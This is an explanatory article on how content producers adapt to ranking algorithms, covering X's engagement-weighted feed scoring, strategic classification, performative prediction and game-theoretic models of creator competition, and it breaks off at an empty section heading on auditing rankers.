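# How content producers change what they make in response to ranking algorithms

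## What a ranking rewards and how producers can respond

A ranking algorithm, or ranker, is a program that scores content and sets the order in which people see it. Search engines rank web pages against a query, and social media feeds rank posts for each user. Answer engines, which are AI systems that retrieve web pages and write an answer from them, rank pages to select which ones to use and cite. Far more content exists than anyone can look at, so the order largely determines who gets an audience. Many producers, from lone video creators to newspapers, therefore change what they make to suit the ranker. Search engine optimization, the practice of adjusting web pages to rank higher, is a familiar example. Researchers in economics and machine learning study what producers will make under a given ranking rule and whether users end up better or worse off.

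### How a ranker works

Most rankers work in stages. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a first stage that uses little computation to pick a wide set of candidates, a second that scores each candidate, and a third that adjusts the list as a whole, for instance to keep it varied. In search, the score mainly estimates how relevant a page is to the query. In a feed, it usually predicts engagement, meaning measured reactions such as clicks, watch time, comments and shares.

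X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, and *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces a post through the version released in 2025. When a user opens the main feed, the system gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. It drops posts that are more than 48 hours old or that the user has already seen. A machine-learning model then predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement with each remaining post, and the weighted sum of those probabilities is the post's base score. The system then applies multipliers that lower the scores of replies and posts from strangers, and finally mixes in advertisements.

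The score is S = Σ wₖpₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability of reaction k and wₖ is the weight on that reaction. Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the probabilities are forecasts, while the weights are the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth. In the 2023 version, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Suppose the model predicts that 10% of viewers will like post A, 2% will repost it and 1% will reply. Its score is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.205. For post B, the model predicts twice the likes and reposts (20% and 4%) but replies from only 0.2% of viewers. Its score is 0.10 + 0.04 + 0.027 = 0.167, so it ranks below post A.

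In August 2026 X published new weights, which lowered the reply weight to 5.0. That change alone would put B ahead, by 0.15 to 0.12. Such reversals seem to be rare among real posts. When Li and Gao applied the new weights to tweets from the 2024 US election, the order hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.995. The new weights also made copying a post's link worth 40 times as much as a like, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026).

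### Why position is worth having

Items at the top of a list get more attention, but rankers also put better items at the top, so a plain comparison of clicks mixes the two effects. Greminger (2022), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, analyzed 166,039 hotel searches from 2012 and 2013 on the travel site Expedia. In about 30% of them, Expedia had listed the hotels in random order, so a hotel near the top was on average no better than one near the bottom. Hotels in these searches still gained clicks and bookings from a higher place, and cheaper hotels gained more than expensive ones. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) reports a randomization run by a company that matches customers with professionals. Position mattered a great deal, above all in the first few places, but much less than the company had estimated from its non-randomized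 data.

A small advantage in ranking can bring a lot more customers when people search a keyword millions of times. In search advertising, the first slot earns about five more clicks per thousand showings than the second (0.0048 per showing), a figure that *Performative Power* (2022) takes from an earlier study by Narayanan and Kalyanam.

Attention brings producers money through bookings, sales and advertising. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) notes that YouTube creators' income is proportional to their views. Attention can also bring political influence. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users of X to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Among people who had been using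 the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithmic one became 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively and 3.7 points more likely to follow a conservative account. These results give activists a reason to care how the algorithm scores their posts, although party identification did not shift and the experiment measured attitudes, not votes.

### What producers can change

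The response can be quick. X published its weights on August 13, 2026, and fifteen days later *X Opens Algorithm* (Houghton, 2026) explained to musicians what native video, reply loops and link penalties meant for promoting their work.

Wording and packaging are the easiest things to change. In January 2026 the technology site PiunikaWeb (2026) told its readers that one reply that the author answers is worth roughly 150 likes, and anyone who believes that will end a post with a question. The advice used the 2023 reply weight, which X has since cut by more than half. Producers adapt to what they believe the ranking rewards, and that belief can be out of date. X's published code makes this mistake easy, because it still contains remnants of old rules. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2023 release multiplied the scores of paying, "verified" authors by up to four, and that parts of those boosts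 remain in the repository although the live system no longer runs them.

Some producers go further and change the format of their work. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) reports that musicians have altered the length and structure of their songs in response to Spotify's algorithm and payment rules. As an example of changed subject matter, it reports that personalized recommendation has led studios to make low-budget films for specific audiences. The paper treats changes in quality separately. A director who pays for a better script makes the film more attractive to every viewer, while one who turns it into a horror film gains the horror fans but may lose other viewers.

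Producers can also change how much they make. A YouTube channel can make eight quick videos a month instead of two careful ones, which gives it more chances of a hit. Platforms have some defense against this. For example, X's code includes a multiplier meant to diversify the authors in a feed. Producers can also join or leave a platform. A chess channel might stop posting when it no longer earns enough to cover the price of its camera. Hron and colleagues cite a 2020 model by Mladenov and colleagues in which producers leave when their exposure, the share of user attention that the ranker gives them, falls too low.

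### Gaming and improvement

Producers can raise an item's score by making it better for users, which is improvement, or without making it better, which is gaming. Actual edits often don't fit neatly into either category.

Suppose a town council votes to close one of five library branches, and the local newspaper runs the story under the headline "Council meeting, May 14". Of 1,000 people who see it, 20 click. An editor changes the headline to "Your library may close in June", and 120 click. Of those 120, 50 use the branch that is closing. The edit is an improvement for them because they needed the news and most would have missed it under the old headline. The other 70 use the branches that are staying open and clicked because the word "your" misled them, which makes that part of the increase gaming. A ranker that counts clicks registers a sixfold increase but cannot separate the improvement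 from the gaming. The headline "Elm Street library to close in June" would keep the improvement and remove the gaming, but it would get about 70 fewer clicks.

Strategic classification is the study of scoring rules when those being scored spend effort or money to change their features and score better. A central question in the field is whether a rule can encourage improvement without also rewarding gaming.

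### When producers respond to each other

A producer's best choice depends on what other producers make. The standard tool for such situations is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no producer can gain by changing only their own.

In a simple example, two producers compete for 100 users, of whom 60 want football videos and 40 want chess videos. The ranker shows each user a video on the topic they want, and if both producers cover that topic, they split its users evenly. Each cell gives the number of users won by Producer 1, then by Producer 2.

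| | Producer 2 makes football | Producer 2 makes chess |
|---|---|---|
| Producer 1 makes football | 30, 30 | 60, 40 |
| Producer 1 makes chess | 40, 60 | 20, 20 |

If both producers make football content, either one can go from 30 users to 40 by switching to chess, so that pair of choices is not an equilibrium. Once one makes football and the other chess, neither gains by switching, because the football producer would drop from 60 users to 20 and the chess producer from 40 to 30. In equilibrium, the producers specialize in different kinds of content, and every user gets something.

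If 70 users now want football and 30 want chess, two football producers get 35 each, and either would get only 30 by switching to chess. Both stay with football and the chess fans get nothing, although nobody set out to exclude them. In this small game, the minority topic survives only if more than a third of users want it. Choices at equilibrium are stable but can still be bad for users. Hron and colleagues read the content produced at equilibrium as the content that the algorithm implicitly encourages.

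### Why tests on existing content can mislead

Platforms commonly try out a new ranker with an A/B test, in which a random group of users gets the new version while the rest keep the old one. Such a test is good at measuring how users react to existing content but poor at measuring what producers will do next. Hron and colleagues explain that producers are hard to split into separate test groups and often adapt only some time after the launch.

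The earlier example of 60 football fans and 40 chess fans, with one producer on each topic, shows how large the error can be. The platform notices that chess fans also click on football, and tests a ranker that gives football half of their attention. In the test, football's audience rises from 60 to 80 and chess keeps 20. Clicks go up, and chess fans still see plenty of chess. After the launch, though, the chess producer switches to football, because half of the football audience is 40 users, twice what chess now brings. Chess disappears from the platform, whereas the platform expected, based on the test, that its audience would only halve.

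A similar doubt applies to proposals tested only on old posts. Li and Gao suggest lowering the score of any post that is predicted to draw few replies and quotes. In their simulation, this cuts the exposure share of tweets that link to low-credibility sources by about 5% at a moderate setting and 8% at a strict one. It works because, among tweets with equal total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the replies, reposts and quotes on low-credibility tweets, against 46.4% on high-credibility ones. But the people who wrote those tweets did not face this penalty, although the weight of 13.5 on replies already gave them some reason to seek them. If posts with few replies were penalized, a dubious site could end every post with a question, and the difference that the proposal relies on might well shrink. The near-perfect correlation between X's old and new orderings has the same limitation, since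 it was also measured on tweets that had already been written.

### How researchers study producers' responses

Researchers use models, experiments and observation of live platforms, and each can answer questions that the others cannot.

Researchers can use a model to work out what producers would do under stated assumptions, even with a ranker that nobody has built, and to explain why an outcome arises. But a model cannot establish that real producers behave that way. Hron and colleagues, for instance, assume that producers are rational, know everything relevant and have full control over how the ranker represents their content. They concede that full control is perhaps the least realistic of these assumptions.

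In an experiment, researchers change one thing for a randomly chosen group, so any difference from the other group beyond what chance would produce must come from the change. The result covers only the change and the people tested. Gauthier and colleagues found clear effects on political attitudes when they switched X's algorithm on and none when they switched it off, so if they had only switched it off, they would have reported that the algorithm does nothing. They also studied users rather than producers. Randomizing producers on a live platform is much harder, so researchers often run small writing contests instead, with a ranker they control and far lower stakes than a publisher faces.

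Researchers who study live platforms can observe real producers whose income is at risk. One approach is to read the platform's code, but this gives an incomplete picture. Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 points at which X's running code depends on a model, list or setting that is missing from the 2025 release. More often, researchers look for a natural experiment, an event such as a ranking change that affects some producers more than others, and compare the changes in the two groups. This method is called difference-in-differences. If traffic falls from 100 to 70 at the affected sites and from 100 to 90 at less affected ones, the estimated effect is a loss of 20. The estimate is valid only if traffic in both groups would otherwise have moved in parallel and the ranking change did not affect the comparison group. Ranking changes can violate the second condition because readers who no longer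 reach one site may land on another. If some of the lost readers went to the comparison sites, the true loss is smaller than 20.

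## Theory of adapting to a known scoring rule

In the simplest models of adaptation, one party publishes a scoring rule, and everyone subject to it decides whether a better score is worth changing for. These models leave out competition between producers. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces the problem with an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books at home to predict which applicants will succeed. But books are cheap, and parents who know the rule can buy many that nobody reads.

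### The strategic classification game

The game has two players, a designer and a subject. The designer first publishes a rule that accepts or rejects each possible set of features. The subject, who starts with features x, sees the rule and may change them to y at a cost c(x, y). Subjects choose the change that gives them the most after subtracting its cost. The designer wants each decision to match what the subject deserved on the *original* features, so all changes count as gaming here. For example, filling an attic with books may help a child get accepted, but it does not make the child a better student. Since the designer knows the costs, it can work out how subjects will respond to each rule and publish the one that will be most accurate after they respond. Economists call this solution a Stackelberg equilibrium.

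Suppose a search engine decides which pages to accept into its index. The quality of pages is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and those above 0.6 deserve acceptance. Acceptance is worth 1 to a page's owner, who can raise the page's score above its quality by d at a cost of 5d, so no owner will raise a score by more than 0.2. If the search engine ignores this and sets its threshold at 0.6, every page above 0.4 gets in, and a fifth of all pages are wrongly accepted. If it sets the threshold at 0.8, it accepts all the pages above 0.6 and no others.

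Hardt and colleagues prove that a raised threshold works for a large class of costs, which they call separable. A separable cost has the form c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}, which is a value for where the subject ends up minus a value for where it started, and never less than zero. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books, and giving books away costs nothing. A subject who wants to be accepted will move to the accepted set of features that costs least to reach. The designer can therefore also accept every set that costs more to reach, without changing who gets in. This reduces any rule to a threshold on c₂, so the designer only has to choose one number. The designer can choose it by testing thresholds on a sample of cases with known answers. With a large enough sample, the chosen threshold's accuracy is almost certain to be as close as the designer likes to the best achievable.

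The problem can be far harder with other costs. If subjects can choose between several ways of changing, each with a separable cost, a version of the method still works, but its computing time grows exponentially with the number of ways. For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to get within a certain margin of the best rule, where the margin shrinks as the population grows. This means that no efficient algorithm can do it in all cases unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The result holds even if the designer knows the right answer for every subject, and even if costs behave like distances. It does not rule out an efficient method that always gets within a fixed margin, such as one percentage point.

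The designer also has to know, at least roughly, how much effort or loss each change would involve for the person making it. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from the Brazilian social network Apontador, using a rough model of this burden for spammers. For example, a spammer who removes the malware link from a message loses the point of sending it. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even when they deliberately introduced errors into the model and there was only a little gaming.

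### Who pays for accuracy

The threshold of 0.8 classifies every page correctly, but the owners of good pages below 0.8 must spend to get in. The amount they need falls from 1 at quality 0.6 to 0 at quality 0.8, and averages 0.5. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden of a rule as the average cost that deserving subjects must bear to be accepted. Half of the deserving pages are above 0.8 and require no spending, so the burden here is 0.25.

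| Threshold | Pages that get in | Wrong decisions | Social burden | Total spending per 100 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | above 0.4 | 20% | 0 | 10 |
| 0.7 | above 0.5 | 10% | 0.06 | 10 |
| 0.8 | above 0.6 | 0% | 0.25 | 10 |

Total spending is the same in every row, so in this example a stricter threshold does not reduce the amount of gaming. It shifts the spending from the owners of bad pages, who give up, to the owners of good pages, who now have to inflate their scores to get what they deserved anyway.

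Milli and colleagues prove that the conflict is general if looking more deserving takes more effort. Any rule that is more accurate after gaming than the naive rule also imposes a higher social burden, and the most accurate rule imposes the highest burden of the rules worth considering. They conclude that designers should often choose a rule between the naive one and the most accurate one. In the example, going from 0.6 to 0.7 removes half of the errors and imposes a quarter of the full burden.

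The burden also falls unevenly. A small publisher with no specialist staff might pay 10d for a rise of d. It could then afford a rise of only 0.1, so at a threshold of 0.8 its pages between 0.6 and 0.7 would stay out although they deserve to be in. Milli and colleagues give the example of a social media company looking for influencers, where rich people can buy followers but others have to attract them. If one group's costs are κ times another's and the groups are otherwise alike, the gap between their burdens is (κ − 1) times the burden of the better-off group, so the gap widens as that burden increases. Groups can also start with different scores. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so a higher threshold would burden them more even if raising a score cost everyone the same.

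### When a rule can induce improvement

These results depend on the assumption that subjects can only game the scoring rule. If the 5d in the example produced real quality, the threshold of 0.6 would cause no errors, because the pages that started between 0.4 and 0.6 would deserve their places by the time they got in. The designer would then want subjects to respond, as long as they did so in the right way.

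Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when a designer can use a scoring rule to encourage the kind of effort they want. In their model, a subject divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions, and the designer sees only the resulting features. For example, a student's grade may depend on a test and homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each, while an hour of preparing to cheat adds 3 points to the test alone and an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework alone. If the teacher grades only the test, the student cheats. If both count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the average and an hour of either kind of cheating adds 1.5, so the student studies, even though cheating would raise either mark faster.

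A grading scheme can get the student to study only if cheating and copying can't earn the same marks in less time. Matching one hour of studying on both marks takes 2/3 of an hour of cheating and 2/3 of an hour of copying, or 4/3 hours in total. This is longer than studying takes, so suitable weights exist. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the same marks would take only 2/5 + 2/5 = 4/5 of an hour, and no grading scheme that rewards higher marks could get the student to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that a designer can induce an action exactly when no mix of other actions produces at least as much of every feature with less effort.

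Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if any rule that rewards higher features can induce the desired effort, then a simple weighted sum can. X's score for a post is a weighted sum of predicted reactions. If no choice of weights makes improving a post the best way to raise its score, a more complex formula built on the same predictions will not help, and X would have to measure something else. In their restaurant example, a review site ranks restaurants by their ratings and number of visitors. A restaurant can pay for fake reviews or fake visits, but better food raises both numbers. The example suggests that a new measure is useful if improvement raises it along with the others while gaming it takes separate effort.

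The designer has to know how much time or money each way of raising the score takes, which is difficult in practice. A teacher may have some idea of how long cheating takes, but a platform can easily be wrong about what a thousand fake comments cost, and the price can fall after the platform has chosen its weights.

### Retraining on data that the rule has changed

In practice, designers often skip the calculation and retrain their model when it starts to go wrong. Performative prediction, a field that Perdomo and colleagues founded in 2020, is the study of what happens then. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains the framework. For a model θ, let D(θ) be the data that arise once the model is in use. The model is *stable* if it has the lowest error of any model on D(θ), so that retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. It is *optimal* if no other model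 θ′ would have a lower error on D(θ′) than θ has on D(θ).

The search engine example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose the company sets its threshold in steps of 0.01, starts at 0.60, and later learns which pages were good. Pages between 0.40 and 0.60 have all moved up to exactly 0.60. None of them is good, so the company raises the threshold to 0.61. Pages from 0.41 upwards then move to 0.61, most of the pages at the new threshold are again bad, and the company raises it again. After ten rounds it reaches 0.70, where half of the pages at the threshold are good. A further rise would appear to exclude at least as many good pages as bad ones, so the company stops there with 10% of decisions wrong, although a threshold of 0.80 would get them all right. The company cannot see this in its data, because the producers of bad pages would give up only after the threshold had moved. Every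 threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 is stable in this example. Milli and colleagues point out that stopping at a lower threshold places less burden on deserving subjects.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes, β measures how strongly a shift in the data changes the direction in which training adjusts the model, and γ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best setting. Under this condition, each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance to less than a thousandth of its original size. If producers react strongly to small changes in the ranking, ε may exceed γ/β, and retraining may then fail to converge.

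A model can also become accurate by changing what people do, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. If a platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. If the platform expects little interest in chess videos and ranks them low, few people will watch them. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate predictions of social events are always possible, however the predictions influence the outcome, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. This is a problem for the field's usual goal, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes as finding algorithms whose models work well on the data those models induce. A ranker could meet that goal while producers made worse and worse content, as long as the content was predictable.

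### When places are limited

A threshold can accept every page that reaches it, but only one page can be first in a list of search results. If all owners raise their scores by 0.1, each spends 0.5 and the order doesn't change, but an owner who stopped while the others continued would fall behind.

In *Strategic ranking*, Liu, Garg and Borgs (2021) model a school that has a fixed number of places and admits applicants by rank. An applicant's score is their skill multiplied by a factor that grows with effort, which applicants prefer to avoid. Liu and colleagues prove that in equilibrium each applicant's chance of admission is the same as if nobody had made any effort. More skilled applicants can reach any given score with less effort, so overtaking them isn't worth the effort for the less skilled. Those admitted work just hard enough to keep it from being worthwhile, much as the winner of a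 second-price auction pays what the runner-up was willing to bid.

The same reasoning applies if the search engine has room for 40% of pages and takes those with the highest scores. If no owner made any effort, the pages above 0.6 would get in. But the owner of a page just below 0.6 would spend up to 1 on getting a place, enough to raise its score to almost 0.8, so the pages above 0.6 have to reach 0.8 to be safe. Competition produces this threshold of 0.8 without anyone setting it. The right pages get in, but owners have spent 10 per 100 pages to reach the same selection the search engine would have made if they had all done nothing.

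Whether that effort is wasted depends on what it consists of. Liu and colleagues assume that applicants gain only a better rank from their effort, but that the school and society benefit from higher scores, as they would if the applicants had learned something. Similarly, readers benefit if publishers compete by checking their facts, even if the publishers' order stays the same, but nobody benefits if they compete by stuffing pages with keywords.

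A designer can ease the pressure by adding randomness. Suppose the search engine draws its 40% at random from the top 80% of pages. A place in the draw is worth only 0.5, so owners will pay for a rise of at most 0.1, and total spending falls from 10 to 2.5 per 100 pages. But half of the places then go to pages below 0.6. Liu and colleagues find the same conflict in their model: a pure lottery is best for applicants, while a school that chooses between a strict cutoff and a single draw of this kind does best with the strict cutoff. With more than two levels of admission chances, though, some randomness can benefit the school too. When a few applicants are far more skilled than the rest, the school can gain by making them compete for the best chances.

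The original order is sure to hold only if effort is equally productive for everyone. Suppose one publisher has a cost of 5d and another a cost of 10d. The first can lift a page of quality 0.55 to 0.75, while the second can lift a page of quality 0.62 only to 0.72, so the page that started lower ends up ranked higher. Liu and colleagues model such differences as better or worse schooling and find that more randomness narrows the gap in welfare between equally skilled applicants who both have a chance of admission. Their model has one ranking for everybody, unlike a feed that serves users with different tastes.

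### Unknown rules and imperfect responses

In their basic form, all these models assume that subjects know the rule or can predict its rewards. Hardt and colleagues defend this as a cautious assumption, since details of a secret rule can leak and outsiders can often infer them from its decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favors insiders. But such knowledge takes time to spread. Milli and colleagues cite self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. They suggest that a designer who expects gradual learning like this could start with the naive threshold and raise it step by step.

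Subjects who get the rule wrong can hurt themselves and the designer. If the threshold is 0.8 but the owner of a page of quality 0.65 believes it is 0.7, the owner spends 0.25 and the search engine still rejects a good page. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) studies people who misjudge how much weight a rule gives to each feature, and so put too much effort into some features and too little into others. Its user studies support the idea that people respond this way. In its model, the bias can help or harm the firm that runs the classifier. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) uses numerical experiments to explore which rules still draw out the effort the designer wants when subjects know only part of the rule, or only part of how one feature affects another.

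Even people who know the rule may not respond as the theory predicts. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) builds three findings from psychology into the model: people feel losses more than gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point, and overrate small chances. The default weight on losses is 2.25. If that were the only bias among page owners, a loss of 5d would feel like 11.25d, and no one would raise a page's score by more than about 0.09. The supposedly perfect threshold of 0.8 would then reject every page below 0.71, including more than a quarter of the good ones. Lv and colleagues call this over-defense, because the designer guards against gaming that doesn't happen. The opposite error, under-defense, occurs when people change more than a rational person would, for instance because they overrate their chances.

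In tests on five real datasets and a synthetic one, classifiers built for rational subjects lost between 5.5 and 8.4 percentage points of accuracy when subjects were biased. The classifier that Lv and colleagues designed for biased subjects was 9 to 13 points more accurate on those subjects. With fully rational subjects, it ranged from about 3 points worse to 1 point better than the standard one. The tests show that a wrong model of behavior can reduce accuracy, but they provide little evidence about how people really behave, because Lv and colleagues simulated the subjects' responses. They also drew the simulated biases from the same psychological theory as their classifier, which gave it a built-in advantage.

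Evidence from real subjects is scarcer. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* reports a field experiment in Kenya (2020) on decision rules like those digital lenders use to score people on their mobile phone use. Borrowers there have reason to adapt. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, qualifying for a larger loan was one of the five most common reasons people gave for saving money in digital accounts. In the experiment, rules that took into account how hard manipulation is classified people more accurately than standard machine learning did. A designer can therefore gain from anticipating gaming even when the subjects are ordinary people rather than the perfect calculators the theory assumes.

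## Theory of what competing creators make

When a ranker serves users with different tastes, a chess video can be the best item for one user and the worst for another. Producers then have to decide which users to please as well as how much effort to put in. In early models of this decision, producers choose from a short list of topics, while in later ones they can place their content anywhere in a continuous space of tastes.

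### Choosing among a few topics

Search engines traditionally follow the probability ranking principle, listing documents from most to least likely to be relevant to the query. For a fixed set of documents, and under mild conditions, no other order serves users better. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017) examines whether this still holds once authors rewrite their documents to rank higher. In the model, users read only the first result, publishers know how often people search for each topic, and a publisher's payoff equals the benefit its readers get from the page.

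Ben Basat and colleagues measure the harm done by selfish choices with the price of anarchy, which is the highest total value users could get divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. In the earlier example with 70 football fans and 30 chess fans, both producers made football content, so 70 users were served instead of 100, a ratio of 1.43. If every document covers one topic and two producers write equally well, the ratio under relevance ranking is at most 1.5, and no other ranking rule can guarantee a lower ratio.

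Relevance ranking can fail when a document covers two topics. Suppose there are 70 football fans and 30 chess fans. A page devoted to a fan's topic is worth 1 to them, and a page about both topics is worth 0.9 because they have to skip half of it. Relevance ranking puts the football page above the mixed page for every football query. If one publisher writes only about football, a second publisher with a mixed page wins only the chess fans and earns 0.9 × 30 = 27. The second publisher would earn 35 by also writing only about football and splitting the 70 football fans, so nobody covers chess.

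If the search engine instead puts the mixed page first for one football query in three, the mixed page earns 0.9 × (30 + 23.3) = 48 and the football page 46.7, and neither publisher gains by changing. Football fans sometimes get a slightly worse page, but chess fans get something, and the total value to users rises from 70 to about 95. Even in the worst equilibrium, where both publishers choose at random between the two kinds of page, the total is about 91. Ben Basat and colleagues prove that whenever a mixed page is worth more than half as much as a dedicated one, some randomized rule beats relevance ranking for some divisions of users between two topics.

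The principle can also fail when publishers differ in skill. Suppose one publisher's football page would be worth 100 to users and its chess page 99, while a rival's football page would be worth 98 and its chess page nothing. Under relevance ranking, the first publisher writes about football and gets all the readers, nobody covers chess, and users get 100. If the search engine instead flips a coin between pages of similar quality, the first publisher can expect only 50 from football, so it switches to chess and leaves football to the rival. Users then get 99 + 98 = 197. Ben Basat and colleagues design a rule that flips a coin whenever the weaker page has at least 68% of the stronger one's quality. With two publishers, it lowers the worst possible price of anarchy from 2 to at most 1.683.

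Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Competitive Search*, describe how such losses might arise on the web. A page might cover a common topic and a rare one that no other page covers. If it ranks low for the common topic, its author may delete the rare material to make the page more focused, and then nobody can find that information. They also criticize the 2017 model for assuming that the search engine knows which documents are relevant and that publishers profit only as much as users do. The second assumption rules out profitable gaming. This makes the result more striking in one respect, because users lose out even though publishers earn their income by satisfying them.

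### Rankers that let producers settle

Relevance ranking can also leave producers with no equilibrium. *The Search for Stability* (2023) gives an example in which two publishers start with the same document, and changing it costs more the further they move it toward what users want. If matching what users want exactly costs more than half the value of first place, no pair of documents is stable. When the two are tied, either can win all the readers with a tiny improvement, so they keep overtaking each other until matching the leader costs more than it brings in. One of them then returns to its original document, the other can stay first with a smaller change, and the cycle repeats.

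A cycle can arise even when changing content is free. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018) give an example with two producers who choose from three items. The numbers below fit that example and show how satisfied each user is with each item.

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
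| Item B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Item C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

If the ranker shows each user the better match, B beats A by two users to one, C beats B, and A beats C. As in rock-paper-scissors, a producer who knows the other's choice can always pick an item that beats it, so no pair of items is stable.

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove that no ranker can be fair, guarantee an equilibrium and always show something, all at once. By fair they mean, among other things, that equally satisfying items have equal chances of being shown and that the best item for a user has a higher chance than the rest. Their ranker, the Shapley mediator, sometimes shows nothing. It is named after a formula for dividing a joint gain by each participant's contribution. If two items have satisfaction levels of 0.8 and 0.4 for a user, the formula splits the first 0.4 equally between them and gives the remaining 0.4 to the better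 one. The ranker therefore shows the better item with probability 0.6, the weaker one with probability 0.2, and nothing with probability 0.2.

Under this rule, two producers with different items from the table each expect 1.0 displays, while two with the same item each expect only 0.6. Every pair of different items is therefore stable. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz also prove that producers who keep making profitable switches always reach an equilibrium. But in this example the ranker shows nothing a third of the time. A navigation app can leave an advertising slot empty, but few people would use a search engine that returned no results that often.

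In another of their examples, an equilibrium does exist. The ranker shows each of three users the item that matches them best, and one producer can make either of two items. The first wins only one user, who loves it, though the other two like it nearly as much as the rival's item. The second wins two users, one of whom hardly likes it but likes the rival's item even less. The producer makes the second item because it wins more users, and the users' total satisfaction is 2.0, when it would have been 2.6 with the first.

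### Exposure games

Many recommenders have no list of topics. They learn from past ratings to represent each user and each item as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and predict a user's interest in an item from the inner product of the two lists. Hron and colleagues build their exposure game on this kind of recommender. Each producer chooses the embedding of one item, and the probability that a user with embedding c sees producer i's item sᵢ is

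pᵢ(c) = exp(⟨c, sᵢ⟩/τ) / Σⱼ exp(⟨c, sⱼ⟩/τ).

Here ⟨c, sᵢ⟩ is the inner product, and the sum runs over all producers' items. The temperature τ sets how widely the ranker spreads attention. If τ is near zero, each user sees only the best match. A higher τ gives weaker matches a better chance of being shown, as when a platform explores by showing items it is unsure about. All items have length 1, so producers choose what kind of content to make but not how good it is.

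If each producer makes only one item, there may be no stable outcome. Suppose two producers compete for three users whose tastes point in evenly spaced directions around a circle, and the ranker shows each user the closer item. Wherever one producer places an item, the other can place theirs closer to two of the three users. Each producer would therefore need at least two users in a stable outcome, which is impossible with three. Hron and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists if producers can randomize, which they also interpret as making several items and dividing the budget among them. For example, a channel might post both chess and football.

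Technical choices can determine whether producers settle on what to make. Suppose two producers compete in a two-dimensional embedding space and the ranker shows only the best match. If embeddings contain no negative numbers, there is always a stable outcome in which each producer makes a single item, but there may not be one if the engineers allow negative numbers.

The temperature affects what producers make. Suppose half the users are at (1, 0) and want only drama, and the other half are at (0, 1) and want only comedy. Four producers make an equal blend of the two, at (0.71, 0.71), and each gets 25% of the attention. One of them considers switching to pure drama.

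| Temperature | Share of drama fans | Share of comedy fans | Total share after switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 14% | 22.5% |
| 0.1 | 86% | less than 0.1% | 43% |

At the higher temperature, the ranker still often shows drama fans the blends, so the specialist gains few drama fans and loses a larger number of comedy fans. At the lower temperature, the specialist gets most of the drama fans' attention, which is far more than it used to get from both groups combined.

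When the temperature τ is high, an item's exposure generally rises almost in proportion to its score, so a producer does best with the item that has the highest average score across all users. Hron and colleagues prove that, above some temperature, it is an approximate equilibrium for everyone to make content for the average user, meaning that no producer can gain much by changing. When τ is low, being a user's second choice brings almost no exposure, so producers look for a group of users who will rank them first. In this model, exploration makes it harder for niche creators to reach the people who want their work, even if it shows that work to more people.

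The incentive to make average content also weakens as the temperature rises. At infinite temperature, every item gets the same exposure, so no creator has a reason to change what they make. At very high temperatures, a creator who likes chess would lose little exposure by making chess videos, so even a small personal preference could outweigh the incentive to make average content.

Randomness rewards breadth in both models, even though this result seems to conflict with the finding of Ben Basat and colleagues that randomness can get a minority topic covered. In the search example, the broad page served chess fans almost as well as a dedicated one, and only one publisher needed to write it. In the exposure game, every producer moves to the same average, which may suit nobody very well.

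*Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya, Vangala and colleagues, 2024) assumes that producers care about how well an item matches the people who see it as well as how many see it. In equilibrium, each producer puts all its effort into a single dimension of the embedding. In simulations on data from MovieLens, Amazon Music and the clothing rental service Rent the Runway, higher temperatures again made content more similar, so the pattern does not depend on producers caring only about exposure.

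### Auditing a ranker before launch

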